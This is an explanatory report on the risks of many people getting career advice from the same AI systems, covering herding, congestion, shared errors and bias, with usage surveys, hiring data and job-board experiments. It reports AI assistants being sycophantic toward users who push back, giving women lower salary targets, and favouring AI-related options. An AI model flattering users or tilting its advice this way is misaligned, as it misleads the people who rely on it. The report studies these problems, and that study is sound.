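# Risks of Correlated Advice When a Single AI Guides Millions of Career Decisions

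## Three kinds of system that now guide career decisions

Correlated advice is advice that many people get from one source or method, so its errors and effects are similar across those people. Career advice used to come from many different parents, teachers, friends and employment offices, who were often wrong but seldom all wrong in the same way at once. Software now supplies a growing share of it, and a few AI systems each answer a very large number of people. This can lead to four harms. Many people may make the same choice because they follow a shared signal (herding). Each person's chance of success may fall as more people pursue the same openings (congestion). A prediction about a job seeker may change the outcome it predicts. One system's bias may affect everyone who relies on it (discrimination).

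Suppose two people in the same town lose their jobs at the same warehouse, and each asks the same system what to do next. They have similar experience, so it tells both to apply for a porter's job at the hospital. The advice is sound, but the hospital needs only one porter, so at most one of them can get the job. If the system is wrong about what the hospital looks for, both have wasted an application. Neither knows what the other was told. When a few hundred thousand people ask one system, these problems are no longer just bad luck but a feature of the labour market.

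### Who gets the output, and what it decides

What happens next depends on the kind of system. Some produce a score for an agency, some give suggestions to the job seeker, and some will discuss anything the job seeker raises.

A profiling system is a statistical model that scores a job seeker's chance of finding work. A public employment service (the government agency that registers unemployed people, pays or checks their benefits and helps them find work) runs the model on its own records, such as age, schooling and past jobs, without the job seeker asking for advice. A caseworker, the employee who advises the job seeker, can then use the score to decide whether to offer a training course. Austria's employment service built such a model, which led to a court case. The two warehouse workers would probably get similar scores, and they might learn of them only through whether they were offered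 a course.

A job recommender suggests particular vacancies, employers or occupations to job seekers. New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development runs one that compares people's qualifications, experience and skills with the jobs on offer and shows them the matches, according to *Getting Kiwis into work with website upgrade* (2026), a government announcement carried by LiveNews.co.nz. By 10 August 2026, more than 94,000 benefit recipients who must look for work had updated their profiles and could see matched jobs. The software automates matching that staff would otherwise do by hand, and it doesn't use generative AI.

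A chat assistant is a general-purpose AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions in conversation, including questions about careers. The user chooses the question, such as whether to resign, whether a master's degree pays off, or how to word an email to a recruiter. Only the user receives the answer, and it has no effect until they act on it. Unlike with a score, the user can also argue back. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude was sycophantic, meaning it agreed or praised too readily, in 9% of guidance conversations without pushback and 18% of those where the user pushed back. So two people who start with the same question may get different advice depending on how hard each of them argues. This reduces the correlation a little, but sycophancy is an undesirable way to do it.

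These kinds of system are becoming harder to tell apart. *Newsom Launches AI Tool to Match Californians' Skills With State Jobs* (2026) describes a tool, announced in October 2026, that reads an uploaded CV with generative AI and suggests which classes of California state job fit it. Like a recommender, it produces a short list from a fixed catalogue, but it uses the technology of a chat assistant. The site stores nothing from the CV or the conversation, which is good for privacy but means that, unless the state keeps a separate count, there is no record of whether the tool pointed the previous thousand applicants to the same job class.

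The UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which also runs the country's working-age benefits, plans to launch a service in England in October 2026 that combines skills-based job search with personalised careers advice, according to the government's *Jobs and careers service* page. Separately, Anthropic announced that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had chosen it to help build an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, with job seekers as the first users. The Claude-based assistant is to give career advice, explain available support, direct people to the right service and keep information about them between visits.

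### How many people ask

The most detailed count of how often people ask a chat assistant for personal guidance comes from Anthropic, the maker of Claude. Anthropic took a random sample of one million Claude conversations from March and April 2026, kept one per user, and used an automated classifier to find people asking what they themselves should do. Of the roughly 639,000 conversations that remained, 37,657 (about 6%) fit that description. Work and careers accounted for 26% of these, just behind health and wellness at 27%.

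That makes nearly 10,000 conversations about careers, or about one in 65. The sample included only one conversation per person, so the share of users who ask about their career at some point must be higher. The count has weaknesses, most of which Anthropic lists itself. Claude's users are not representative of any population. Another Claude model classified the conversations, and staff checked only a small part of its work by hand.

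The figures for ChatGPT are larger but measure career advice less directly. The Harvard Gazette (2025) reported that "practical guidance" held steady at roughly 29% of ChatGPT messages between July 2024 and July 2025, but that category also includes tutoring, how-to questions and brainstorming, and the share about careers is unknown. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and the price of work* (2026) gives a more relevant figure, reporting that Americans sent ChatGPT nearly 3 million messages a day about wages and earnings in January and February 2026. Of the messages that OpenAI sorted by type, 10.5% concerned an occupation or career, and another 29.5% concerned a specific role, with or without a named employer. If those shares hold for all the wage messages, Americans sent ChatGPT around 300,000 messages a day asking what an occupation or career pays.

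A question about pay is not quite a request for advice, and one person may send several messages. Still, someone choosing between nursing and teaching will probably use the answer. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.4's answers come close to national pay benchmarks for each occupation, but the two warehouse workers need the figure for their own town. Where local pay differs from the national figure, an assistant that gives the national one will mislead everyone there in the same direction.

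Survey estimates vary widely. Allwork.Space's *New Harris Poll And Ruth AI Study* (2026), a press release, reports that 45% of US adults have used AI for career or work-related advice, based on an online poll of 2,131 people in June 2026. The polling firm ran it with Ruth AI, which sells an AI career adviser. In the March Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), 15% of US adults reported using AI for personal advice of any kind.

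Wording must explain much of that gap. "Work-related advice" can include asking how to phrase a report, and some people who ask about a job offer may not think of it as personal advice. The Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 42% of US adults use chatbots to search for information, one of the two most common uses in a February survey of 5,119 adults. It would be odd if more people had taken career advice from a chatbot than had ever used one to look something up, which is another reason to distrust the 45%.

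Young people are the group that matters most here, since they have the most career left to misdirect, and the surveys of them are weaker still:

- Southeastern Oklahoma State University's *Would You Let ChatGPT Choose Your Career?* gives 42% as the share of Generation Z who have used an AI tool for career guidance, and 25% as the share who followed its advice and are glad. Coacci (2025), in *A quarter of Gen Zers have followed ChatGPT's career advice*, took that second figure to a wide audience in *Fortune*. The university sells online degrees to career changers, and its write-up of the questionnaire, which a company called Risepoint ran, gives no sampling method. Only 21% of the 1,000 respondents belonged to Generation Z, so the headline rests on about fifty people.
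- BDO's *Young people turn to AI & social media for career advice* (2026) reports that 29% of 2,000 people aged 18 to 25 in the UK use AI tools to inform career decisions, slightly more than the 25% who use social media influencers. BDO is an accountancy firm and does not explain how it found its respondents.
- Nearly a fifth of respondents in Prospects' *A tenth of graduates change careers due to AI* had used generative AI for careers advice, and 84% of them rated it helpful. Prospects is a British careers website. As Prospects Luminate's *Early Careers Survey 2025* (2025) makes plain, the 4,072 people who answered were its own users, who had already gone looking for advice online.
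- Kogod School of Business' *Student Concerns About AI Tempering Their Use of It in Job Search* (2026) relays a survey by NACE, the American association of college careers offices and employers. A third of US students graduating in 2025 had used AI in their job search, mostly for cover letters, interview practice and CVs. That is help with an application, after the student has chosen the job.

A fair guess is that between a fifth and two fifths of young people in these two countries have asked an AI system about their career. The higher figures come from organisations with something to sell. The lowest dates from early 2025, and AI use has grown since then. Quinnipiac found that the share of adults who research topics with AI rose from 37% to 51% in a year. Even a fifth would mean millions of people using a handful of systems.

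### Vacancies, tightness and trials

Whether this advice does harm depends on how many jobs are available, and testing for harm requires a particular kind of experiment.

A vacancy is a job opening that an employer is trying to fill, and it can cover several positions. In August 2026 the New Zealand site had 2,600 vacancies covering more than 7,700 positions. Labour-market tightness is the number of vacancies per job seeker in an occupation or area, and higher is better for job seekers. Lancaster University's *First steps* gives a British figure from the university's Work Foundation of one starter vacancy for every three young people who are not in education, employment or training, a tightness of about 0.33. This figure is rough because some of those young people are not looking for work and many people outside the group apply for the same jobs. On the New Zealand site, the 94,000 people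 with profiles outnumber the positions by about twelve to one, though they can also find jobs elsewhere.

Tightness is the number of jobs per job seeker, so sending more applications doesn't change it. In Prospects Luminate's *1 in 5 graduates apply for more than 100 jobs* (2026), the share of respondents who had sent more than 100 applications rose from 8% to 13% in a year. If everybody doubles their applications, employers read twice as many and hire the same number. But advice can change tightness within an occupation. If 60 people are seeking 20 porter jobs, tightness is 0.33. If a popular system directs 30 more people to those jobs, tightness drops to 0.22, and the original 60 are worse off even though they didn't ask for advice.

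To learn whether advice works, researchers need to know what would have happened without it. In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the advice (the treatment group) and who does not (the control group). With enough people, the two groups start out alike on average, so a later difference in employment comes from the advice. Comparing people who chose to use a system with people who did not is a poor substitute, because those who seek advice may be more determined or more desperate than those who don't.

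This design has a flaw when it is used to test job advice, because the two groups compete for the same work. Suppose a town has 200 job seekers and 60 openings, and researchers advise 100 of the job seekers, chosen at random. Without the advice, 30 people in each group would have found work. With it, 40 people in the treatment group find work and only 20 in the control group, because the advised people reach the openings first. The trial shows a gap of 20 percentage points, which might persuade a minister to advise everyone, even though the total number of people with jobs is still 60. If all 200 received the advice, nobody would have an advantage and the gap would disappear.

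The loss to the control group is a spillover, an effect of one person's treatment or advice on other people's outcomes. Spillovers can also be good, as when advice sends some people to openings that would have stayed empty, leaving less competition for the rest. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a trial in one town. They have to vary the treatment intensity (the share of job seekers in an area who receive the advice) and compare areas, as a large Danish trial of online job advice did.

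### What the older systems can show about chat assistants

Researchers can check the results of profiling systems and job recommenders because employment services record who registered and who later left for a job. They can then compare a score or a suggestion with the outcome. The maker of a chat assistant sees only the conversation. Anthropic says that transcripts cannot show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom they would have asked instead. Surveys don't settle this either. Although 84% of users found the advice helpful, there was no control group, and someone who missed out on a porter's job because forty others had the same tip would not know that was the reason. No trial has yet measured how one chat assistant advising millions of people affects a labour market.

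Some of the older evidence on recommenders should still apply to chat assistants. The hospital has one porter's job whichever system recommends it, so if a plain recommender can crowd people into the same openings, it is a short inference that a chat assistant naming the same openings can too. The evidence on the size of the effect may not carry over. A recommender picks from a list, and its operator can count how many people saw each vacancy. A chat assistant may suggest an occupation, a degree or a move to another city, and if a hundred thousand people take up the same degree, the crowding appears years later, long after a typical trial of job advice has ended.

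Employment services deal with the unemployed, often under the threat of losing benefits, and a claimant usually cannot opt out of a score. Chat assistants also serve students and people who are restless in their jobs, all of whom use them by choice. The little evidence there is suggests that these voluntary users do not take advice more lightly than claimants do. Anthropic cites research by the UK government's AI Security Institute in which people were very likely to adopt AI guidance even when the stakes were high, and 17% of the Oklahoma respondents had followed AI advice that contradicted a human adviser.

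People who consult an AI by choice may still have nobody else to ask. Only 22% of the people in Anthropic's guidance conversations mentioned another source of support, though others may have had one without mentioning it. Some told Claude they came because they could not reach or afford a professional. BDO found that young people from poorer backgrounds rely more on digital sources than on family and teachers. If that is right, a shared error in AI career advice would do the most harm to people with no second opinion, much as an error in a compulsory score does.

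The GOV.UK assistant could narrow the gap between the two bodies of evidence, because the government offering it also has employment records. Futurescot's *Anthropic to build and pilot a dedicated AI assistant tool* describes it as "entirely optional", with a pilot due to begin in 2026. Anthropic says the project will test, learn and iterate before any wider rollout, but its announcement does not mention a control group. If the department opens the pilot to whoever signs up, it will learn who likes the assistant, but not how the assistant affects job seekers who don't use it. Offering it first in randomly chosen towns, to a different share of job seekers in each, would show whether those who never used it found it harder to get work.

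## What makes advice correlated

Advice from one source can be correlated even when the answers differ. Two people may ask the same system different questions and get different replies, but the advice they get is still correlated if the system makes the same kind of mistake with both.

Such advice can do harm in three ways. First, the shared source may be wrong. If the hospital now hires only porters with a driving licence, and a system keeps recommending the job to people without one, everyone who follows that advice wastes an application.

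The source may also be right, but too many people may act on its advice, as with the single porter job at the hospital. Checking any one conversation would not reveal the problem.

Finally, advice can be correlated even when it differs from person to person, if the source follows one rule in giving it. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (Born, Curhan and Bowles, 2026) reports two large experiments in which four leading AI models advised otherwise equivalent male and female job candidates on negotiating an offer. The models recommended lower salary targets to the women and gave more weight to flexibility, caregiving and well-being, while their advice to the men leaned towards money and promotion. Each woman would see advice that seemed made for her, but the advice to all of them would be tilted the same way.

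### The arithmetic of a shared mistake

Suppose a million people each have their own adviser, and each adviser is independently wrong 10% of the time. About 100,000 people will get bad advice. The standard deviation, which measures how much that number varies by chance, is √(1,000,000 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 300, so the number will almost always fall between 99,000 and 101,000.

Suppose a million people share one adviser that is wrong 10% of the time, and its mistake reaches all of them. The average number misled is 100,000, the same as if they had separate advisers with that error rate. But the actual number is either zero or one million, with a standard deviation of 300,000.

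Each person runs the same 10% risk of bad advice whether the mistakes are independent or shared, so someone thinking only of their own career has no reason to prefer one over the other. The effects on the labour market differ, however. A hundred thousand scattered mistakes send people in many directions, and most of those people know somebody who got better advice. If a million people make the same mistake, they all need the same remedy at once, and friends who got the same advice can't correct them.

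Real advisers fall between these extremes. Let *p* be the chance that an adviser is wrong, *N* the number of advisers, and *ρ* the average correlation between two advisers' errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always err together. If each adviser serves the same number of people, the variance (the standard deviation squared) of the share misled is

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *ρ*)/*N* + *ρ*].

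In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) derive an expression of the same form for AI traders in a financial market. The first term in the brackets shrinks as the number of advisers grows, but the second doesn't. With a million advisers, even a correlation of 0.01 gives a standard deviation of 30,000 people, a hundred times the figure for independent advisers.

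The all-or-nothing picture is exaggerated in one respect, because people ask different questions. If the million split evenly over a thousand questions, and the shared adviser's mistake on one is independent of its mistakes on the others, the standard deviation falls to about 9,500, which is still about thirty times 300. The spread depends on how many separate questions the adviser can get wrong, and "should I leave retail for care work?" is one question however many people ask it. A mistaken assumption behind many answers, such as an outdated view of how fast office jobs are disappearing, would make the adviser's errors on those questions correlated again.

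### Advice as policy

Unlike a careers teacher advising one undecided pupil, a system that recommends an apprenticeship to 200,000 undecided pupils is in effect setting a policy on apprenticeships, even if nobody at the company that runs it decided on one.

Advising one pupil means finding the best option for that pupil, while choosing a policy means finding the way of answering that works best when everyone who asks gets an answer produced that way. The hospital may be the best single application for each of the two warehouse workers, even though the best policy sends one to the hospital and the other to the bus depot. A ministry that wanted to move 200,000 school leavers into apprenticeships would normally count the places first. A company can cause a change of that size by releasing a new version of its assistant, without knowing that it has done so.

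### How a better shared algorithm can lower welfare

The harms described so far come from mistakes or from the number of people following the same advice. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that sharing a source can lower the quality of decisions even when the source is more accurate than the alternatives and nothing unusual happens. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that make similar errors.

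In their model, two firms each want to hire one person from the same pool, and they would agree on who the better candidates are if they could observe quality directly. Each firm ranks the pool using either its own human evaluator or a more accurate algorithm available to both. The human evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate on its list who is still available.

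Suppose three candidates are worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. A human evaluator puts the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 59% of the time. One of the error formulas Kleinberg and Raghavan use is the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely with each pair it puts in the wrong order. It gives these expected values for a firm's hire:

| | Rival uses its own evaluator | Rival uses the algorithm |
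|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own evaluator | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

A firm does better with the algorithm whether or not its rival uses it. If the rival doesn't, the firm gets 6.36 instead of 6.21, and if the rival does, it gets 6.17 instead of 6.15. So both firms adopt the algorithm and get 6.17 each, less than the 6.21 each would get if it didn't exist. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road can slow every driver down.

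When both firms use the algorithm, the loss comes from the second hire, because the firm that goes second gets the algorithm's runner-up. Its own evaluator would have judged the candidates independently, and a candidate ranked first by an independent evaluator is better on average than a runner-up. A firm also benefits when its rival's method is less accurate, because the rival then leaves better candidates behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that where both conditions hold, for any quality of human evaluator there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms will choose even though it leaves them worse off than if both had used human evaluators.

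The loss is usually small and occurs only within a narrow range of accuracy. If the algorithm in the example put the best candidate first 61% of the time, sharing it would give better results than having two evaluators. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's cases, the shared algorithm reduces total value by about 4%, and in another, with three firms, each firm gets 0.551 instead of 0.552. The conditions that allow a loss always hold under the Mallows model but fail for some other patterns of error. Under Plackett–Luce, a standard ranking formula, sharing has no effect.

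If job seekers replace the firms and jobs replace the candidates, the model describes two people choosing between a friend's opinion and a chat assistant. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) extend it to any number of firms and any mixture of shared and private advice. They prove that when everyone selfishly chooses their own source, the total value is at least half of the best achievable. They call this reassuring. Half is a lot to lose, though this is a limit on the worst case and doesn't predict the usual loss. The proof also assumes that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. The guarantee weakens as sources become more systematically biased, and in extreme cases it disappears.

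### The case against worrying

Raghavan has since co-written a defence of monoculture, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026). Hedden and Raghavan address the common complaint that if all firms share an algorithm, a person rejected by one will be rejected by all. They answer that once the first firm has hired its top candidate, the runner-up is at the top of the next firm's list. If the numbers of jobs and candidates are fixed, the same number of people end up without work whether or not firms share an algorithm, although they may be different people.

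They also doubt that sharing an algorithm takes control away from applicants. When firms use different algorithms, someone who sends many applications gets more separate chances, but people with the time and money to do that tend to be better off already. And a single algorithm makes discrimination easier to find and fix than dozens of interacting algorithms do. This applies well to career advice, where correcting one system is far quicker than retraining ten thousand careers teachers.

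One proposal for improving accuracy is a shared algorithm that could average the judgements of many separate ones. In simulations of 1,000 candidates, this pooled algorithm hired the best people, separate algorithms did almost as well, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. Pooling may be impractical, however, because somebody has to produce all the separate judgements first.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is about learning. Suppose people take turns choosing between two options, and each picks whichever has worked out better so far. If the better option has a few unlucky early results, everybody drops it, and there are no new results to correct the mistake. When people belong to separate groups that don't see each other's results, the groups are less likely to all make this mistake. Hedden and Raghavan prove that over a long enough run, separate groups identify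 the better option more often. Hiring is partly protected from this problem because firms can't all hire the same person and have to try others further down the list.

Career advice has less of that protection. A system can recommend the same degree to a million people. If it rarely mentions a small or new occupation, few users will try that occupation, and there will be little evidence that it was a good choice. Hedden and Raghavan note that a minority who ignore the recommendations can supply enough variety for everyone else.

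The fixed-jobs argument is also weaker because job seekers can't see one another's applications, whereas each firm in the model can see who has already gone. Job seekers may therefore crowd around some vacancies while others stay empty, so fewer people find work. The Danish trial of online job advice was designed to measure this crowding.

### Personalised answers

Advice from a chat assistant may not be correlated at all, because the assistant doesn't give everyone the same list. A nurse in Leeds and a welder in Ohio ask different questions and get different answers.

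Personalising advice reduces crowding if it spreads people over more jobs, and it makes some mistakes local. But it does not correct a fault in the rule that produces the answers. If a rule sets every woman's salary target 5% too low, a million women can receive different targets, each fitted to her job and city, that are all 5% too low. The variety also hides the fault, because no two of the women could spot it by comparing their targets. Born and colleagues found the gap in their experiments only because they changed the candidate's gender and kept everything else the same.

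Some advice may hardly vary. *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked for recommendations in several fields repeatedly put AI-related options first.

### Rival providers

Competition among several chat assistants would restore the variety if their mistakes were unrelated. Five providers that each advised 200,000 people and erred independently would cut the standard deviation in the example from 300,000 to about 134,000.

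Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested whether models' mistakes are unrelated. They took multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly and counted how often the models picked the same wrong answer. This excludes agreement on right answers, which would make any two good models look alike. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong answers. In a second set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

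Random guessing is a low baseline for agreement, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and even people who had never met would agree on those more often than chance predicts. Still, a tempting wrong answer about careers would mislead users of every assistant, whatever makes it tempting.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Firms ranked the same CVs for the same job, and each interviewed the top quarter. When 20 firms each used a model picked at random, around 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with 0.3% if the rankings had been unrelated. Some of those applicants must have been plainly unsuitable, so shared error doesn't explain the whole gap.

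Later work reached a similar conclusion from less evidence. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and measured the part of each model's behaviour that the gap between price and true value didn't explain. More capable pairs of models behaved more alike, and sharing a provider made no detectable difference, though only seven models made up the 21 pairs. Combining any number of them could remove only about half of a single model's variance. If that held for careers advice, with a correlation of 0.5 between providers' errors, using five providers would reduce the standard deviation from 300,000 to about 232,000, and using a hundred would hardly reduce it further.

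*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports a higher figure, a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. This probably overstates how similar the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, scored 1 or 0, so an event that surprises everyone pushes all the errors in the same direction. Two careful people forecasting separately would therefore show some correlation too.

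Rival assistants may also read the same sources. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, AI traders kept the price closer to its true value when their information was good. When every trader received the same misleading commentary, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. An outdated page about which occupations are short of staff could similarly mislead several assistants at once.

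Asking several assistants is therefore a weaker check than it seems. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates a panel of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, all 14 are wrong about five times in a hundred million. With a moderate correlation of 0.5 in the simulation's underlying model, they are all wrong 1.5% of the time. Few people consult 14 assistants, but even agreement among three is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected friends.

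### One vendor's hiring records

The largest body of data on real outcomes comes from employers. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the records of pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers. The records cover about 3.4 million people and 4.2 million applications between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish how at least 50 current employees played from how random people in its database played. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8% of applications. Bommasani and colleagues treat these as rejections because a typical position drew about 2,400 applications, and staff could not read them all.

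Of the 522 people who applied to exactly ten positions, the models recommended rejecting 4%, or about twenty people, from all ten. The result for four applications is more reliable because it covers about 35,700 people. The models recommended rejecting 10% of them from all four positions, compared with the roughly 3% expected if the decisions were independent and made at the average rate. One reason for the difference is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days, so one poor performance could count against them throughout that period.

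Repeated rejection could also reflect differences in ability rather than shared error, since good evaluators working separately would reject the same weak applicants. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of ability. They compared their results with an earlier study that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, in which repeated rejection was about as common as independent decisions would predict. But the invented applicants were designed to be equally appealing, which removed the differences in quality that separate employers would have agreed on, so the contrast is weaker evidence about algorithms than it first seems.

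The models' decisions were also only partly correlated. Bommasani and colleagues had pymetrics run 495 of its models on a random sample of 939 applicants, and the least successful applicant passed 52. An applicant would need about 25 applications to bring the chance of failing all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

The records also show how an average can hide the effects of one method. US regulators look for discrimination when one group's selection rate falls below four-fifths of the most successful group's. Across all jobs combined, pymetrics's results passed this test for every racial group, but 10.6% of individual jobs failed it for Black applicants, and those jobs received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. These figures cover only the minority of applicants who gave their race. Someone checking a chat assistant's advice for bias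 could miss it in the same way by averaging over every occupation.

This evidence applies only partly to advice. It does make it more plausible that one company's method can produce linked outcomes for real people, even when each employer has its own model. A chat assistant typically runs one model for all its users, so its advice is probably at least as closely linked. But shared advice can harm people by sending many of them after the same job, rather than by shutting one person out of many jobs as a shared screen can, so the 4% figure has no direct counterpart among people taking advice.

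People can also ignore advice, unlike a job rejection. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 400 people chose a pension portfolio and received a recommendation. How far their initial choice was from the recommendation largely determined how far their final choice was from it, which suggests that most of them barely moved. By contrast, *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes, although people may say they followed advice when they didn't. The same review cites evidence that people seldom adopt moral advice when the AI justifies it badly.

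The number of people misled scales with the share who follow the advice. If 250,000 of the million people act on the shared adviser's recommendation, either all of them are misled by the same mistake or none are.

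## Herding: many people drawn to the same occupations

Herding happens when many people make the same choice because they follow one another or a shared signal instead of their own information. A school leaver who picks law because her friends picked it is herding. So is one who picks it because a website recommended it to her and many others, even if she never learns what they chose.

Herding does damage when many people base their choice of occupation on very little information. But people can be right to make the same choice, as when everyone in a town stops training as a shipwright after its only shipyard closes.

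### How three people can start a crowd

The standard explanation of herding dates from 1992, when Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that sensible people who watch one another can all end up making the same mistake. An information cascade begins when a person's best choice no longer depends on what they privately know. The economist Abhijit Banerjee independently published a similar model that year and called it herd behaviour.

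Suppose a college opens a course in fitting heat pumps that is equally likely to be a good or a bad choice. Each person in the town hears one private tip about it, which is right 70% of the time. They decide in turn whether to enrol, and each can see what earlier people chose but not the tips they heard. The names below come from the worked example in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field.

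1. Ann decides first and has only her own tip. It is good, so she enrols.
2. Bob can tell from Ann's choice that she heard something good. If his tip is good too, he enrols. If it is bad, the two tips cancel out and he tosses a coin. Suppose he enrols.
3. Carol sees two enrolments. Ann certainly had a good tip and Bob probably did, which puts the chance that the course is a good bet at about 75%. Carol's own tip is bad, which lowers the chance to 57%. That is still better than even, so she enrols against her own tip.
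4. Dan knows that Carol would have enrolled whatever she had heard, so her choice tells him nothing. He is in the same position as Carol and enrols too, as does everyone after him.

The thousandth person sees 999 enrolments, but the evidence behind them is Ann's tip and perhaps Bob's. If *p* is the chance that a tip is right, the line eventually settles on the wrong choice with probability (1 − *p*)(2 − *p*) / [2(1 − *p* + *p*²)]. The table compares this with the result if 25 people shared their tips and went with the majority.

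| Chance that a tip is right | One person acting alone is wrong | The cascade is wrong | 25 people pooling their tips are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 37% | 15% |
| 70% | 30% | 25% | 2% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.1% |

Watching other people helps a little, but far less than talking to them would. Cascades also start quickly. If tips are right 70% of the time, the chance that no cascade has begun after ten people have chosen is about one in 2,400.

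A cascade is easy to break, though, because it rests on little information. Suppose the college publishes discouraging figures on how many of its trainees found work, and the figures are as reliable as a single tip. The chance that the course is a good bet drops from 75% to 57% before the next person counts their own tip. Anyone with a bad tip will now stay away, so later people can learn from others' choices again. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch used this fragility to explain why fads can end as suddenly as they begin.

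### When nobody sees what the others chose

Now suppose that Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan each ask the same chat assistant about the course on the same evening, and it recommends the course to all four. They converge without seeing one another's choices, and it doesn't matter who chooses first. A cascade spreads from person to person, but a shared assistant can lead people in a hundred towns to the same choice in one day.

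The assistant also replaces the private tips. If it is right 70% of the time and everyone obeys it, the whole town is wrong 30% of the time, which is slightly worse than the cascade. It has to be right more than about 75% of the time to do better than the cascade. A good assistant may well manage that, since it has read far more about heat pumps than Ann's uncle has. But the townspeople together still hold plenty of information, and none of it affects the outcome.

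Shared advice also makes it harder for Carol to judge how much to trust the crowd. In the 1992 model, she knows that two enrolments reflect at most two tips. If Ann and Bob both followed the assistant, their enrolments reflect only one source. Carol doesn't know this, so after allowing for her own bad tip she still puts the chance that the course is good at 57%, when it should be 50%. Shared advice can therefore start a cascade among people who never consulted the assistant.

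The college's discouraging figures may not stop people from converging on the same occupations either. The figures have to reach the people asking for advice or change the assistant's answer. An assistant that searches the web might find them within days, while one that relies on its training data may not reflect them until its maker releases a new version.

### Do job seekers follow a crowd they can see?

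The cascade model leaves out competition for jobs. In the model, people lose nothing when others make the same choice, but in a labour market someone else may take the job they wanted. A long list of applicants could mean that a job is good or that it is hard to get, and only an experiment can show which of these influences job seekers more.

LinkedIn ran an experiment for 16 days in March 2012. *The More You Know* (Gee, 2016) analysed the results for 2.3 million people who viewed more than 100,000 job postings. LinkedIn showed a randomly chosen quarter of these people how many others had already applied for each job they opened. The rest saw the same postings without the number.

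Seeing the number made people slightly more likely to apply. Among those whose first posting took applications on LinkedIn, the share who finished an application rose by 0.09 percentage points from a base of 2.5%, a relative increase of 3.5%. For jobs on an employer's own site, where LinkedIn could track only whether someone started an application, the relative increase was 3.6%.

An increase in applications when postings show their number of applicants is not enough to establish herding. If people were following the crowd, the increase should have been larger for a posting with 200 applicants than for one with five, and if they were avoiding competition, it should have been smaller. Gee found no consistent pattern in either direction. The only sign of one was that the increase shrank slightly as the number grew for jobs on employers' own sites, but this result was only weakly significant.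 Her best explanation is that any extra information makes people more comfortable about applying. The effect was larger for women and newer members on some measures, which loosely fits that explanation.

Opposite reactions may also have cancelled each other out. In a follow-up survey about a hypothetical job posting, 50% of respondents used the number to avoid competition, 22% to find popular jobs, and 27% to reduce uncertainty.

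Three experiments that Facebook ran on its job board between March and August 2019 gave a clearer answer (Bhole, Fradkin and Horton, 2021, *Information About Vacancy Competition Redirects Job Search*). The board mostly carried full-time jobs that didn't require a degree. Some job seekers, chosen at random, saw labels in their search results, such as "Be one of the first to apply" on vacancies with fewer than five applications, or "21 - 50 applications" on busier ones. The pooled data contain about 29.4 million observations, each for one job seeker in one experiment.

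Applications to vacancies with fewer than five previous applicants rose by 3.8%, ranging from 0.9% to 6.4% across the three experiments. Applications to vacancies with 51 to 200 previous applicants fell by just under 1%. Total applications rose by 0.59%, so people shifted toward vacancies with fewer applicants and also applied for a few jobs they would otherwise have skipped.

The two experiments probably had different results because people saw the number at different points. On LinkedIn they had already opened the posting, while on Facebook they could compare a whole list before choosing. Some of the Facebook effect may also come from the wording, since "Be one of the first to apply" invites people to apply as well as telling them that few others have.

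Job seekers had reason to avoid crowded vacancies. Bhole and colleagues found that, among employers who recorded interviews on the site, late applicants were more than 65% less likely to get an interview than the first applicant for the same vacancy. Stronger candidates may apply sooner, so applying early may not explain the whole difference.

*Competition avoidance vs. herding in job search* (Fradkin, Bhole and Horton, 2026), the published version of the research, adds a survey experiment in which 1,189 people chose between two imaginary employers that differed in pay and in the number of applications received. People preferred the employer with fewer applications, especially if they had looked for work in the past year. Among respondents who also saw an AI's estimate of their chance of an offer, the number of applications had about 43% less influence on the choice.

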